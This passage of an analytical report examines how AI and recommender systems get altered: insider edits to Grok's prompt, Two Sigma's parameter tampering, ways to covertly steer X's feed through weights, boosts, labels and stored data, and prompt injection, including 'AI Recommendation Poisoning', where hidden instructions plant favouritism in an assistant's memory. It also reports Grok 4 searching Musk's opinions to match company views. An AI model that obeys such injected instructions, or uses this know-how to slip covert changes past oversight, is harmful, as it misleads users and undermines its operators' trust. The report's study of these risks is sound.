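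| RAGFlow server | Unknown | Keys to model providers | Intruders altered the application to copy keys, with no reported effect on answers |
| Kestra server | Flaw in the login | Secrets and computing power | None reported |
| MLflow servers | Request forgery | Cloud credentials | None reported |
| Malicious LiteLLM release | Key that the developers had not revoked | Users' credentials | None reported |
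| MONAI Label server | Flaw in the handling of file names | Control of a university's machine | None reported |
| Grok, February 2025 | Employee's edit, missed by reviewers | Control of the prompt | Yes |
| Grok, May 2025 | Edit that bypassed review, apparently by an employee | Control of the prompt | Yes |
| Two Sigma | Employee's write access to a database | Control of trading-model parameters | Yes |

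Outsiders took credentials, computing power or both in seven of their eight attacks. None of the eight was reported to have changed a model's answers, but all three insider cases were.

Motive probably explains much of the difference. An outsider can sell a key or mine cryptocurrency on a stolen machine without knowing anything about the company that owns it. To profit from changing a model's answers, they would need to know what the model does, who relies on it and how a particular change would bring in money. Employees already know this, and they may care about the answers for political or personal reasons.

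Some of the outsiders could have changed models and apparently chose not to. The ShadowRay attackers could have overwritten their victims' models on Hugging Face, but the clusters' job histories are fairly good evidence that they mined cryptocurrency instead. Microsoft could also reconstruct much of what the LiteLLM intruders did. Because the intruders' activity could be traced in these cases, the lack of reported changes is some evidence that they made none.

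However, theft is much easier to detect than a changed answer. Using a stolen key runs up a bill, and mining slows the machine down. Security companies build their products to notice such signs, and they reported most of the outsider cases in the table. An investigator who finds a miner will remove it and replace the keys, but may never compare the model's answers with those from before the break-in. Hugging Face did report on the state of its public models after its July 2026 break-in, but most victims have published nothing comparable.

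The decoys that researchers put on the internet can't settle the matter either. Nobody relies on a decoy's answers, so an attacker who wanted to influence people would have no reason to change them.

The Grok cases suggest that subtle changes could easily escape notice. Users caught the February edit because they could read the prompt, which most companies keep secret. They caught the May edit because Grok mentioned South Africa in reply to questions about baseball. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, the replies would have been on topic, and a user would have needed a record of earlier answers to notice the change. Platformer expects such interventions to become more subtle and more personalised.

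A model can also seem to have been tampered with when no intruder was involved. In July 2025 users found that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. In a statement that Willison quotes, xAI said the model had reasoned that it should align itself with the company's views. xAI then added an instruction to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis.

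Outsiders who break in have therefore probably rarely changed a model's behaviour so far, because stealing is easier and makes money sooner. The evidence about insiders is much weaker, because three cases can't show how often employees alter models, and an edit made with a valid password may not trigger any of the alarms that catch a thief.

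## How a recommender is steered through its settings and data

An insider at a social network could change what millions of people see without altering the model that predicts their behaviour. Other software selects the posts the model evaluates, sets how much each prediction counts and holds back some posts, and much of it runs on settings that are quick to edit. X, formerly Twitter, has published large parts of the code behind its "For You" feed, so outsiders can check how this works in a real recommender.

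### From millions of posts to one feed

Scoring every post for every visitor would take too long, so X first chooses candidates. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which explains the code X released in August 2026, says X gathers a few thousand posts for each new request. A program called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the visitor follows. Phoenix, X's main recommendation model, searches for promising posts from all other accounts.

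Phoenix then predicts what the visitor would do with each candidate post. According to xAI's own description of the project, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the ranking model is a transformer (the kind of neural network behind chatbots) adapted from Grok-1. JOPR counts about sixty predictions for each post, including the chance that the visitor will like it, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it.

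Another program combines these predictions into a ranking score, which further rules adjust. For example, X multiplies the score by 0.75 if the visitor doesn't follow the author. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, so that one busy account can't fill the feed. The best 50 posts go through final checks, which can remove a post or put it behind a warning, and the visitor sees 35.

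### The ranking score

The basic score is a sum over all the actions that the model predicts:

score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Engineers choose these action weights and store them as settings, unlike the weights inside the model, which it learns in training.

Suppose a small recommender predicts only likes, replies and reports, with action weights of 1, 10 and −100. It is ranking two posts for one visitor.

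| Post | Like | Reply | Report | Score | Score if the report weight is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 + 0.20 − 3.00 = −2.70 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.15 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.15 | 0.25 |

Post B scores well above post A under the owner's settings. If an intruder sets the report weight to 0, post A overtakes post B without any change to the model's learned weights. The model still predicts a 3% chance that the visitor will report post A, but that prediction no longer affects the post's score.

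Post A moves ahead once the report weight is closer to zero than about −1.7, so the intruder wouldn't have to set it to zero. Raising the reply weight would also work, but it would have to go from 10 to more than 295. A change that large would reorder almost every feed, and somebody would probably notice.

X's formula has the same form. The August weights below come from *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article on the release. JOPR gives the same values for likes, copied links and reports. The December weights come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model.

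| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 | Weight in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send the post by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Choose "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

In August, X gave a reply a weight of 5. With that month's weights, post A would score −6.87 and post B −0.109. Without the report weight, they would score 0.15 and 0.125, so the same edit would move post A above post B on X.

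But real posts rarely have a 3% chance of being reported. Antipov notes that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. At that rate, the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds, and likes are only one of many terms. Setting the report weight to zero would therefore have a fairly small effect on the scores of ordinary posts and mainly raise those of posts that people are likely to report. An owner who monitored only average scores might not notice the change.

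The order of posts depends on how the weights compare with one another. The report weight stayed at −234 from August to December, but the like weight rose, so a predicted report offset 468 equally probable likes in August and only about 330 in December. The "not interested" penalty also became weaker relative to a like, even though X had increased it. An intruder could weaken a penalty in the same way, by raising the weights of other actions, and an alarm on the report weight alone would miss this.

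Frequent changes also make an intruder's change harder to notice. Mick lists five successive values for "not interested" in under four months, and the first two increases were exactly 10% each. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* says platforms often adjust their ranking weights. An engineer who sees a new value in the settings may assume a colleague was running an experiment.

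### What X's published code leaves out

Twitter first released its code in March 2023. According to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, key parameters and the model's weights were missing, although a separate file listed the weights given to actions such as replies. CSMaP reports that a reply counted as much as 27 reposts, while *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* puts a reply's weight at 13.5. Both figures may be right, because the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that the company updated the file soon after releasing it.

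*How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* also points out that the 2023 code gave every action weight a default value of zero. The real values had to come from somewhere else. This arrangement lets engineers tune a feed without releasing new code, but it also lets anyone else who can change the stored values do the same.

X released the next major version in January 2026 but withheld the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. X updated the code in May, and Roberg found that the new version referred to more than sixty named settings in a missing module (*xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*). X published the weights on 13 August, along with its filtering rules and the code that trains and runs Phoenix.

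The August release still leaves out important parts. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, lists the trained numbers inside Phoenix, the prompts for a system called Grox, some rule files and the advertising auction. X also replaced several severity cutoffs with the dummy value 9.99. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) quotes a 2023 post in which Elon Musk, who owns X, promised that anyone would be able to work out fairly accurately what the platform would probably show its users. The August code doesn't make that possible, because outsiders need the trained model to calculate the probabilities that go into the formula.

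Outsiders also cannot confirm that X's servers run the published code. In December Mick found that X had begun to look up labels for posts that fish for replies. These labels are supposed to cancel the points such posts earn from predicted replies, but the last switch in the ranking code was not public, so he could only guess that the rule was active. In July Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check the running system against the public code, as TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported. Without such a check, an employee could change a live weight and leave the public copy unchanged. Similarly, in July 2025 the public copy of Grok's prompts lacked the lines that xAI later blamed for the chatbot's antisemitic replies.

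### Boosts for chosen accounts

An intruder can use a boost or an allow-list to promote one person without changing the action weights. A boost multiplies the ranking score of every post from certain accounts, and an allow-list exempts certain accounts from the usual rules. CSMaP found that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying accounts by between two and four. An engineer could apply the same kind of multiplier to a list of names.

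The 2023 code also sorted authors into groups, with labels such as "author_is_republican". Fortune (2023) reports that the labels were said to be for metrics only and that Musk said he hadn't known about them. A label used only to count posts doesn't affect anyone's feed, but an intruder could add one rule that boosts or demotes every author who has that label.

The best-known allegation of a personal boost concerns Musk. In February 2023 Platformer, relying on unnamed sources, reported that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the scores of his posts by 1,000 after he complained about his low view counts. Musk said a review of his likes and views showed the reports were false. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* mentions the criticism that he increased his own reach but adds no evidence. The code Twitter released some weeks later couldn't settle the matter because key parameters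 were missing.

A factor of 1,000 would override almost any ordinary ranking. A post scoring 0.001 would rise to 1, well ahead of post B's 0.15. Even if the allegation is true, it wasn't a hijacking, since Musk controlled the company.

Smaller boosts have limited effect in X's current design. Mintlify's *Scoring and ranking*, which documents the January 2026 code, shows that X rescales every negative total before it applies the later adjustments. JOPR describes the rescaled totals as a tiny band just above zero, below every post with a positive total. A fourfold boost would leave post A near the bottom of the feed because its score would still be tiny. To move it higher, the intruder would also have to weaken the report penalty.

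X boosts posts by little-known authors, and changing the follower limit can greatly widen the group that qualifies. The boost can lift one new post to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed. According to Mick, authors needed fewer than 1,000 followers in August, but by December the limit was 50,000. Antipov adds that some of the boost's settings depend on which experimental group a user is in. If an intruder changed a setting for only one group, most users, including most of the company's staff, would see a normal feed.

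### Demotion rules, stored data and the candidate pool

Other rules hold posts back. X can label a post or an account for spam, malicious links, violent images and many other reasons, and a separate system determines what each label does. JOPR found 26 checks that apply only if the visitor doesn't follow the author. A post with the wrong label can therefore disappear from strangers' feeds while the author's followers still see it. The author keeps getting likes from regular readers and may think everyone else has lost interest.

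An intruder who can write labels could use them to suppress chosen people's posts. Antipov found a label called `FOR_EMERGENCY_USE_ONLY`, which keeps a post out of the home feed and puts it behind a warning elsewhere. Rules can also apply to one country's politics. JOPR describes a filter that removes certain posts from recommendations, which X added to comply with Brazilian electoral law. An intruder could write a similar rule for another election, and it would look like routine legal compliance.

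X is testing a tool that shows users which labels it has applied to them, starting with a random group of accounts at least a year old. Social Media Today quotes the company as saying it wants people to be able to check whether a platform is limiting their reach. The tool might expose a false label, but it wouldn't reveal a changed action weight or a boost for somebody else.

An intruder could steer a feed more precisely by changing stored data about users and posts. *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* describes code that guesses a visitor's gender with a confidence score and also carries judgements about posts. Phoenix also uses each visitor's recent interactions. If an intruder added fifty false likes for gambling posts to one person's history, the model would probably predict more interest in gambling and show that person more gambling posts. This would leave every setting correct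 and would not change anyone else's feed.

Intruders can also tamper with the candidate pool, since a post that isn't in it can't rank. Removing an author from the index that Phoenix searches would keep new readers from finding them. An engineer investigating a complaint might look for a low score or a demotion label and find neither, because X never scored the post.

### How altered rankings become training data

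Recommenders learn from how people respond to the posts they see, and the ranking decides which posts people see. An altered ranking can therefore distort the next version of the model.

Suppose posts C and D are equally appealing, and that 10% of visitors like a post at the top of the feed but only 5% like one further down, because fewer people pay attention to it. An intruder boosts C to the top and leaves D below, so the recorded like rates are 10% for C and 5% for D. A model trained on these records without accounting for position will predict twice as many likes for posts similar to C as for posts similar to D. After the owner finds and removes the boost, the model will still favor posts similar to C, and they may stay near the top. They then collect more likes there, which reinforces the error in the next round of training.

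Engineers can reduce this effect by recording where each post appeared and allowing for it in training. Correcting for posts that nobody saw is harder. Antipov explains that X counts a negative reaction for ranking only if the post reached the person through the home feed. If an intruder keeps a post out of people's feeds, it generates very little data, positive or negative, that could correct a low estimate by the model.

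The loop preserves some changes better than others. If the intruder sets the report weight to zero, the recommender might show post A to 100,000 people, who respond as the model predicted, with 10,000 likes, 2,000 replies and 3,000 reports. A model trained on those records still learns that people report such posts, so restoring the report weight would push them down again. Recovery is possible because X predicts each action separately. A recommender that learned only to maximise clicks or replies would have no record of people's objections.

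But the intrusion would also have changed the users' accounts. Some of those 100,000 people would have followed post A's author, and those follows would remain after the owner restored every setting. The author's new posts would reach them through Thunder, avoid the 0.75 multiplier and skip the 26 checks on strangers' posts. Likes that users gave during the intrusion would stay in their histories and influence which posts Phoenix chose for them. People's views may also be slow to return to normal. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) reports that the effects of X's algorithm on political attitudes persisted after users went back to a chronological feed.

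How long the distortion lasted would depend on how often the owner retrained the model and how much old data it kept. Security companies and xAI have not described any intrusion involving a feed of this kind, so the argument is based on how such models learn and not on a measured case.

### Manipulation without write access

Outsiders who can't edit a recommender try to influence its inputs. The system still follows its owner's settings, so this isn't hijacking, but the aim is often the same.

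Fake accounts are the oldest method. A seller can use them to give a product good ratings, and a political group can use them to report an opponent's posts. In X's formula, the weight for reports multiplies the probability that a particular visitor will report the post, not the number of reports it has received. When X published its weights, some people concluded that one report would cancel 468 likes, which would have made mass reporting very powerful. X's developers added an explanation of how the weights work to the code the next day. According to Antipov, reports mainly affect recommendations to people who behave like those who reported the post, and reports from people who opened it through a shared link don't have the same effect. JOPR cautions that coordinated reports could still influence training, moderation or other systems outside the formula.

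The two example posts show that fake accounts may have little ability to change a ranking. Suppose that, under the owner's original settings, they raised the predicted chance of a visitor liking post A to 100%. Post A's score would rise only to 1 + 0.20 − 3 = −1.8, still far below post B's. To put A ahead, they would also have to lower its predicted chance of a report from 3% to about 1% for every visitor they wanted to reach.

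Some outsiders study the rules instead. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned in 2023 that people could use the published formula to game the feed, and Mick now tells authors in posts which actions X rewards. Gaming the feed this way takes almost nothing beyond the time to write a post. X can respond by changing the rules, as it did in November 2026 when it added the labels for posts that fish for replies.

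Recommenders that use language models are also open to prompt injection, because they read text that sellers write. If a shopping assistant compares product pages, a seller can add a sentence to its page telling the assistant to rank that product first, much as Fabian Stelzer's post made Grok advertise an AI service.

Microsoft (2026) found companies using a more lasting version, which it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". A website offers a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request that contains a hidden instruction as well as the page to summarise. The instruction may tell the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant saves this in its memory, it may favour the company in later, unrelated conversations.

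Microsoft identified more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. Free tools generate the prompts, so a company pays little more than the cost of adding a button to its website. These counts don't measure how often assistants follow the prompts. A prompt that works affects only people who click the button and use an assistant with a memory.

The evidence for attacks using hidden images is weaker. Some image formats store a transparency layer, which an AI model may handle differently from a screen. Noever and McKee (2025), in *Exploiting Alpha Transparency in Images to Manipulate AI Recommender Systems*, describe how an attacker could use this difference to show one picture to people and another to the model. In one demonstration, a picture of the moon landing made Microsoft's Copilot recommend surveillance cameras. Most of their account is a tabletop exercise,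 without success rates or costs, in which an invented criminal group attacks TikTok. As a simple remedy, they suggest flattening the layers into one before the model processes the image.

Poisoning a model through its training data alone can take a lot of data. For their hardest hidden task, Salem and colleagues supplied nearly half of an image classifier's training pictures. On a platform with hundreds of millions of users, few outsiders could supply close to that share.

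Someone with write access avoids these difficulties. One edit to the report weight applies to every post and visitor and requires no fake accounts. The same person may be able to switch off the spam filters that would have caught an outsider. Outsiders also have to leave their fake accounts, posts or buttons where others can find them, and Microsoft found some, whereas an edited weight may be recorded only in the company's own logs.

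## What happens to people when a feed's ranking is altered

No outsider is publicly known to have taken control of the ranking on a major platform's feed. It may have happened anyway, because a platform might miss such a change, or find it and say nothing. The evidence of what a takeover would do to people is therefore indirect. It comes from cases where platforms broke their own rankings by accident, and from studies in which researchers changed people's feeds on purpose and measured the results.

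### Ranking failures at Facebook and Instagram

From October 2021 to March 2022, Facebook's News Feed failed to demote many of the posts it was supposed to. The Verge, citing an internal report, wrote that the failure affected up to half of all News Feed views and that views of misinformation rose by as much as 30%. Facebook's engineers noticed the rise in October but couldn't find the cause. The problem faded within weeks, then came back several times before they fixed it in March.

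Half of the views passed through a ranking that might not have applied its penalties, but that doesn't mean half of the posts were harmful. A 30% rise may also add little to one person's feed. If 10 of every 1,000 posts someone saw had been misinformation, the number would have risen to 13. Across a platform with nearly two billion daily users, that is a lot of extra misinformation, but the figures don't show how many people believed it.

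An intruder could cause a similar failure by weakening a penalty, such as the weight for reports in X's ranking score. Facebook's experience suggests that a well-staffed company may need months to trace an altered ranking even when nobody is hiding anything. But Facebook's fault was intermittent, which made it harder to trace. An edited setting may be easier to find because it stays in place and may appear in a log of changes.

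Instagram had a more conspicuous failure in February 2025, when an error filled some users' short-video feeds with graphic violence. Even people who had chosen the strictest setting for sensitive content saw it. Users complained at once, and Meta, which owns both platforms, soon apologised and said it had fixed the error, but did not explain the cause.

The two cases differ mainly in whether users could notice the problem. Anyone can recognise a violent video that doesn't belong in their feed, but a Facebook user who saw three more misleading posts in a thousand couldn't have known. An intruder who wanted to influence people would probably prefer a change like Facebook's.

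### An experiment with hostile posts on X

The closest thing to a deliberate takeover is an experiment that researchers ran on X without the company's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues describe a browser extension that intercepted each participant's "For You" feed before it appeared. The extension sent the posts to the researchers' server, which reordered and returned them. This added about three seconds when a participant first opened the feed.

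The researchers used a language model to check each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. About a tenth of the posts that participants normally saw met this test.

The 1,256 participants were Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans, and the researchers recruited them in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. For the first three days, everyone saw their usual feed. For the next seven, the researchers ran two separate experiments, each with a control group whose feed stayed the same:

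- With 727 people, they tested the effect of pushing hostile posts far down the feed. This cut exposure to such posts by 91%.
- With 529 people, they tested the effect of adding hostile posts that agreed with the participant's own politics. This raised exposure by 23%.

Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards people in the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with the control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more were 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). These intervals are wide, so the true effects could be close to zero or nearly twice as large as estimated.

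Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. Two points sounds like a lot in this comparison mostly because the national average moves slowly. The comparison doesn't mean that the effect of one week would last three years. The researchers sent the final survey the day after the experiment ended, so they could not tell how long the feelings lasted.

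Moods changed more than opinions of the other party, but only briefly. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw more hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points higher and their sadness about 4 points higher on a 100-point scale. People who saw fewer reported similar decreases. By the final survey, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in either emotion.

Few participants understood what had happened to their feeds. They had agreed to install the extension, but 74% said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that the researchers hadn't made. The experiment had no statistically significant effect on how long people used X or how often they liked and reposted posts. A platform that monitored only those measures might therefore miss a similar change by an intruder. But it could compare millions of users, and so detect much smaller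 differences than an experiment with 1,256 people.

In some ways the experiment probably understates what an intruder could do. The researchers could only add posts that had appeared in other participants' feeds, and they added about 11 a day on average. Someone who controlled X's ranking could choose from every post on the platform, reach people on their phones as well as their computers, and continue for months.

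The choice of participants probably made the measured effect larger than it would be among X users in general. The researchers accepted only people with a party allegiance whose feeds contained at least 5% political or social posts, and they recruited them in an election year. A person who uses X to follow football would see few of the re-ranked posts and would probably react less to the change.

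### Switching X's whole algorithm on and off

A longer experiment tested the effect of X's own ranking. In 2023, users could choose between the "For You" feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. That summer, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

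About three-quarters of participants had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment, so Gauthier and colleagues could study both what happens when people start using the algorithm and what happens when they stop.

Among the 1,206 people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one led to more conservative views on several issues than keeping the chronological feed did.

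| Outcome | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of policy priorities that matched Republican ones | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

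Gauthier and colleagues also combined related questions into scores and measured each score's shift in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The shift was 0.08 for views on the Trump investigations, 0.11 for policy priorities and 0.12 for attitudes to the war in Ukraine. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 would move somebody from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Party allegiance and hostility towards the other party didn't measurably change.

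These averages include everyone assigned to a feed, even people who didn't stay on it. About 85% said they used their assigned feed most or all of the time, so the effect on people who did was probably somewhat larger.

Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Among the 3,759 people who had already been using it, those who switched to the chronological feed held much the same opinions after seven weeks as those who didn't. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more conservative posts and fewer from traditional media, and some users began to follow conservative activists, whose posts continued to appear in the chronological feed. If so, posts from accounts that people followed during a hijacking would also keep appearing in their feeds after the owner restored the settings.

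The evidence that the effects last is indirect, because the researchers didn't turn the algorithmic feed on and then off again for the same people. The two groups may also have differed from the start. The algorithmic feed was X's default, so people on the chronological feed had usually chosen it deliberately and may have been more sensitive to a change of feed. The finding about followed accounts makes the researchers' explanation more plausible but doesn't rule out this alternative.

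The experiment also differs from a hijacking because participants knew which feed they were using, whereas an intruder would change a feed without telling anyone. Moving from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one adds posts from strangers and reorders everything at once. An intruder would more likely adjust an algorithm that people already used, and Gauthier and colleagues didn't test that kind of change.

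### Why experiments on Meta's platforms found no effect

Gauthier and colleagues describe a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in which academics working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but the researchers found no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. At first sight, this contradicts both experiments on X.

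| Change to the feed | Feelings towards the other party | Opinions on political issues |
|---|---|---|
| X: fewer hostile posts for a week | 2.11 points warmer | Not reported |
| X: more hostile posts for a week | 2.48 points colder | Not reported |
| X: algorithm switched on for seven weeks | No detectable effect | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| X: algorithm switched off for seven weeks | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
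| Facebook and Instagram: algorithm switched off | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

Much of the contradiction comes from comparing people who start using an algorithm with people who stop. The Meta study tested only stopping, which had no detectable effect on X either. A small sample probably doesn't explain the result on X, because the group that could stop was about three times as large as the group that could start. An algorithm may therefore influence people when they first use it, even though removing it years later has no detectable effect.

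That can't be the whole explanation, because Piccardi and colleagues studied people who were using X's algorithmic feed, and a week with fewer hostile posts still made them warmer towards the other party. Their explanation is that a chronological feed changes the mix of posts in many ways at once, and some of those changes may cancel out. Moving only the hostile posts is a much more precise test of whether such posts make people more hostile.

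Differences between the platforms may also matter. Piccardi and colleagues report that Americans use X more than any other platform for political discussion, so its algorithm may have more political posts to rank. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the platforms' owners may also have different aims. They mention possible concerns about studies that depend on a platform's cooperation, and they ran their own without X's. But they also found no effect from switching off the algorithm, so there is no need to suppose that Meta's involvement distorted the results of its studies.

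A hijacker would probably gain more from promoting a chosen kind of post than from breaking a platform's ranking. Broken ranking might drive users away without changing their minds, while promoting certain posts could shift users' feelings slightly without most of them noticing. The measured effects are small, though, and neither experiment on X tested whether people would vote differently. Party allegiance did not change, which is a reason to doubt that a few weeks of altered ranking could swing many votes, although a small shift might matter in a very close election.

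### The French case against X

Experiments that measure a feed's effects on people can't establish who decided how the feed should work. French prosecutors have been trying to establish that at X since January 2025, when they received two complaints on the same day.

One complaint came from Eric Bothorel, an MP from President Emmanuel Macron's party. Courthouse News reports that he complained of recent changes to X's algorithm and "apparent interference in its management" since Elon Musk bought the company. He also said users were seeing a narrower range of opinions. The other complaint came from a cybersecurity director in the French public administration. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that this official said a major change to the algorithm had led to a surge of hateful posts and was meant to skew democratic debate in France.

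In July 2025 the Paris prosecutor's office asked the gendarmerie, one of France's national police forces, to investigate X and the people who ran it (Parquet de Paris, 2025). It said the complaints alleged that X's algorithm had been used for foreign interference, and that French researchers and public institutions had contributed information. One of the suspected offences was altering the operation of an automated data processing system as part of an organised group. This offence covers many kinds of computer sabotage. A copy of the penal code published by the Council of Europe defines it as hindering or distorting such a system's operation. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if an organised group is responsible.

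X denied the allegations and called the investigation politically motivated. Hendrix reports that X refused the authorities' demands, which it said included access to its recommendation algorithm and to real-time data about all users' posts. X also questioned the motives of the researchers it said would examine the algorithm.

Prosecutors then widened the case beyond the feed, adding suspected offences involving Grok after it produced sexualised images of real people and posts denying the Holocaust. On 3 February 2026 investigators searched X's French offices. The Parquet de Paris (2026) summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. X called the allegations "baseless", and neither Musk nor Yaccarino attended.

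The US government has declined to help the French investigation. Fortune (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the Justice Department accused France of using a criminal case to regulate an American company's business. Without American help, investigators may struggle to get records and witnesses from X's headquarters.

On 6 May 2026 prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put independent investigating judges in charge. The announcement by the Parquet de Paris (2026) lists nine groups of suspected offences, which still include tampering with a data processing system, along with offences involving child sexual abuse images, personal data and sexual deepfakes. The prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including X Corp and xAI, under formal investigation. In France this makes someone an official suspect, but it is neither a conviction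 nor a decision to hold a trial. If those named don't appear when summoned, the judges can issue a warrant that also places them under formal investigation.

The judges don't appear to have decided yet whether to place Musk under formal investigation. In late August, *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026) reported that Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, had called for this in a book due out in September. She would have had no reason to call for it if the judges had already done it.

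In November 2025 the Parquet de Paris (2025) announced an investigation of TikTok that includes the same tampering offence X is suspected of. The announcement cites a French government report that described a critical risk of public opinion being manipulated on TikTok, especially around elections.

### Whether an owner can tamper with its own system

The tampering charge is unusual because the suspects include the system's owner. An intruder who secretly changed X's ranking would clearly be distorting a data processing system, but X is entitled to change its own software and does so constantly. Two rulings by France's highest court for criminal cases, the Cour de cassation, support different conclusions, and neither case involved a recommender.

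In the earlier case, the chief accountant of a chamber of commerce used a software tool to alter accounting entries that were already final. He argued that the law applied only to outsiders and that he was correcting mistakes. The Cour de cassation (1999) upheld his conviction, ruling that changing data in breach of regulations is an offence even if the person has the right to use the system and means no harm.

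The later case concerned software that let pharmacists delete records of cash sales before closing their accounts. The tax authorities pursued the companies that made and sold it. The Cour de cassation refused to let the case go ahead, ruling in *Arrêt n°2790 du 7 janvier 2020* (2020) that the law on computer offences doesn't apply to someone who has the right to access and change data and deletes some of it without hiding this from any other users of the system.

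The 2020 ruling seems to favour X, since the company has the right to change its own settings. But prosecutors could argue that the protection applies only to changes an owner doesn't hide. Much would then depend on whether the people who read a feed count as "other users of the system". A pharmacist's colleagues clearly count, because they work with the same records. A person scrolling X also uses its system, but can't see the settings and has never been told about most changes to them.

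The 1999 ruling would help the prosecutors more if they could name a regulation that X's changes broke. The accountant in that case broke specific accounting rules that forbade later alterations. No comparable rule fixes the correct order of posts in a feed, so it is hard to say what standard a distorted feed departs from. Prosecutors might compare the feed with what X told its users, or with European rules on how platforms must manage risks to public debate.

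The accountant's case is also relevant to hijacking by employees, because he was technically able to change the entries but had no right to. An engineer who secretly edits a feed's ranking is in a similar position. Breaking a company's own policy may not be enough for a conviction, however, because the accountant had broken rules set by the state.

A conviction would mean that an owner can commit the same crime as an intruder, but a change that X's owner approved still wouldn't be a hijacking.

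Prosecutors would also have to prove that somebody made the alleged change, and a political slant in the feed isn't enough to prove that. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts in 2023, but they cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Musk bought Twitter. A system that learns from what people click on can develop a slant that nobody chose, so investigators would need records of who changed which settings and when. X's published code doesn't contain those records.

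## How altered models have moved money

A trading model works somewhat like a recommender. It scores each share or bond by its expected return, much as a feed scores posts to rank them, and the investment firm puts more money into those with higher scores. The firm's computers can trade on the scores without a person choosing, and its accounts record every trade. The effects of a changed setting are therefore easier to measure at a trading firm than at a social network.

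The best-documented case is from Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund firm that manages more than $60 billion, according to Reuters reporter Stempel.

### The database at Two Sigma

Two Sigma combines forecasts from many models. Employees called modellers design the models, and the firm approves each one before trading on it. In a January 2025 order against Two Sigma, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment firms, described how this process failed.

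According to the order, Two Sigma kept the models' code in a protected file but stored large parameters, the numbers the code uses in its calculations, in a database called celFS. Many employees could write to celFS. Any of them could therefore change what an approved model did without changing its code, and a review of the code alone would have missed the change.

Employees began warning about the weakness in 2019. In May 2022 somebody accidentally overwrote parameters, and the firm responded with a ticket system for changes. Nobody reviewed the tickets, so they could help an investigator trace a bad change later but couldn't prevent one. ThinkAdvisor's *Ex Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) reports that the SEC found the firm took four years to deal with the problem.

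According to the SEC, one modeller was already exploiting it by the time of the accident. He changed parameters in fourteen live models between November 2021 and August 2023, causing some funds to gain over $400 million more than they otherwise would have and others to lose about $165 million. Two Sigma put the gains at $450 million and the losses at $170 million, according to West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025).

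Two Sigma's clients came out ahead as a group, but the clients who lost did not benefit, because the gains went to other funds. Two Sigma's employees invest in some of the funds that gained, according to West Side Spirit. The clients who gained had also taken risks that the firm never intended, and might have lost money in a different market.

Two Sigma repaid the $165 million voluntarily and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. It settled without admitting the SEC's findings, so no court has ruled on them.

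### How removing a correction enlarges a bet

Stempel writes that Two Sigma required each new model's predictions to complement those of its existing models. If two models rely on the same evidence and the firm adds their forecasts together, it counts that evidence twice and bets too much on it.

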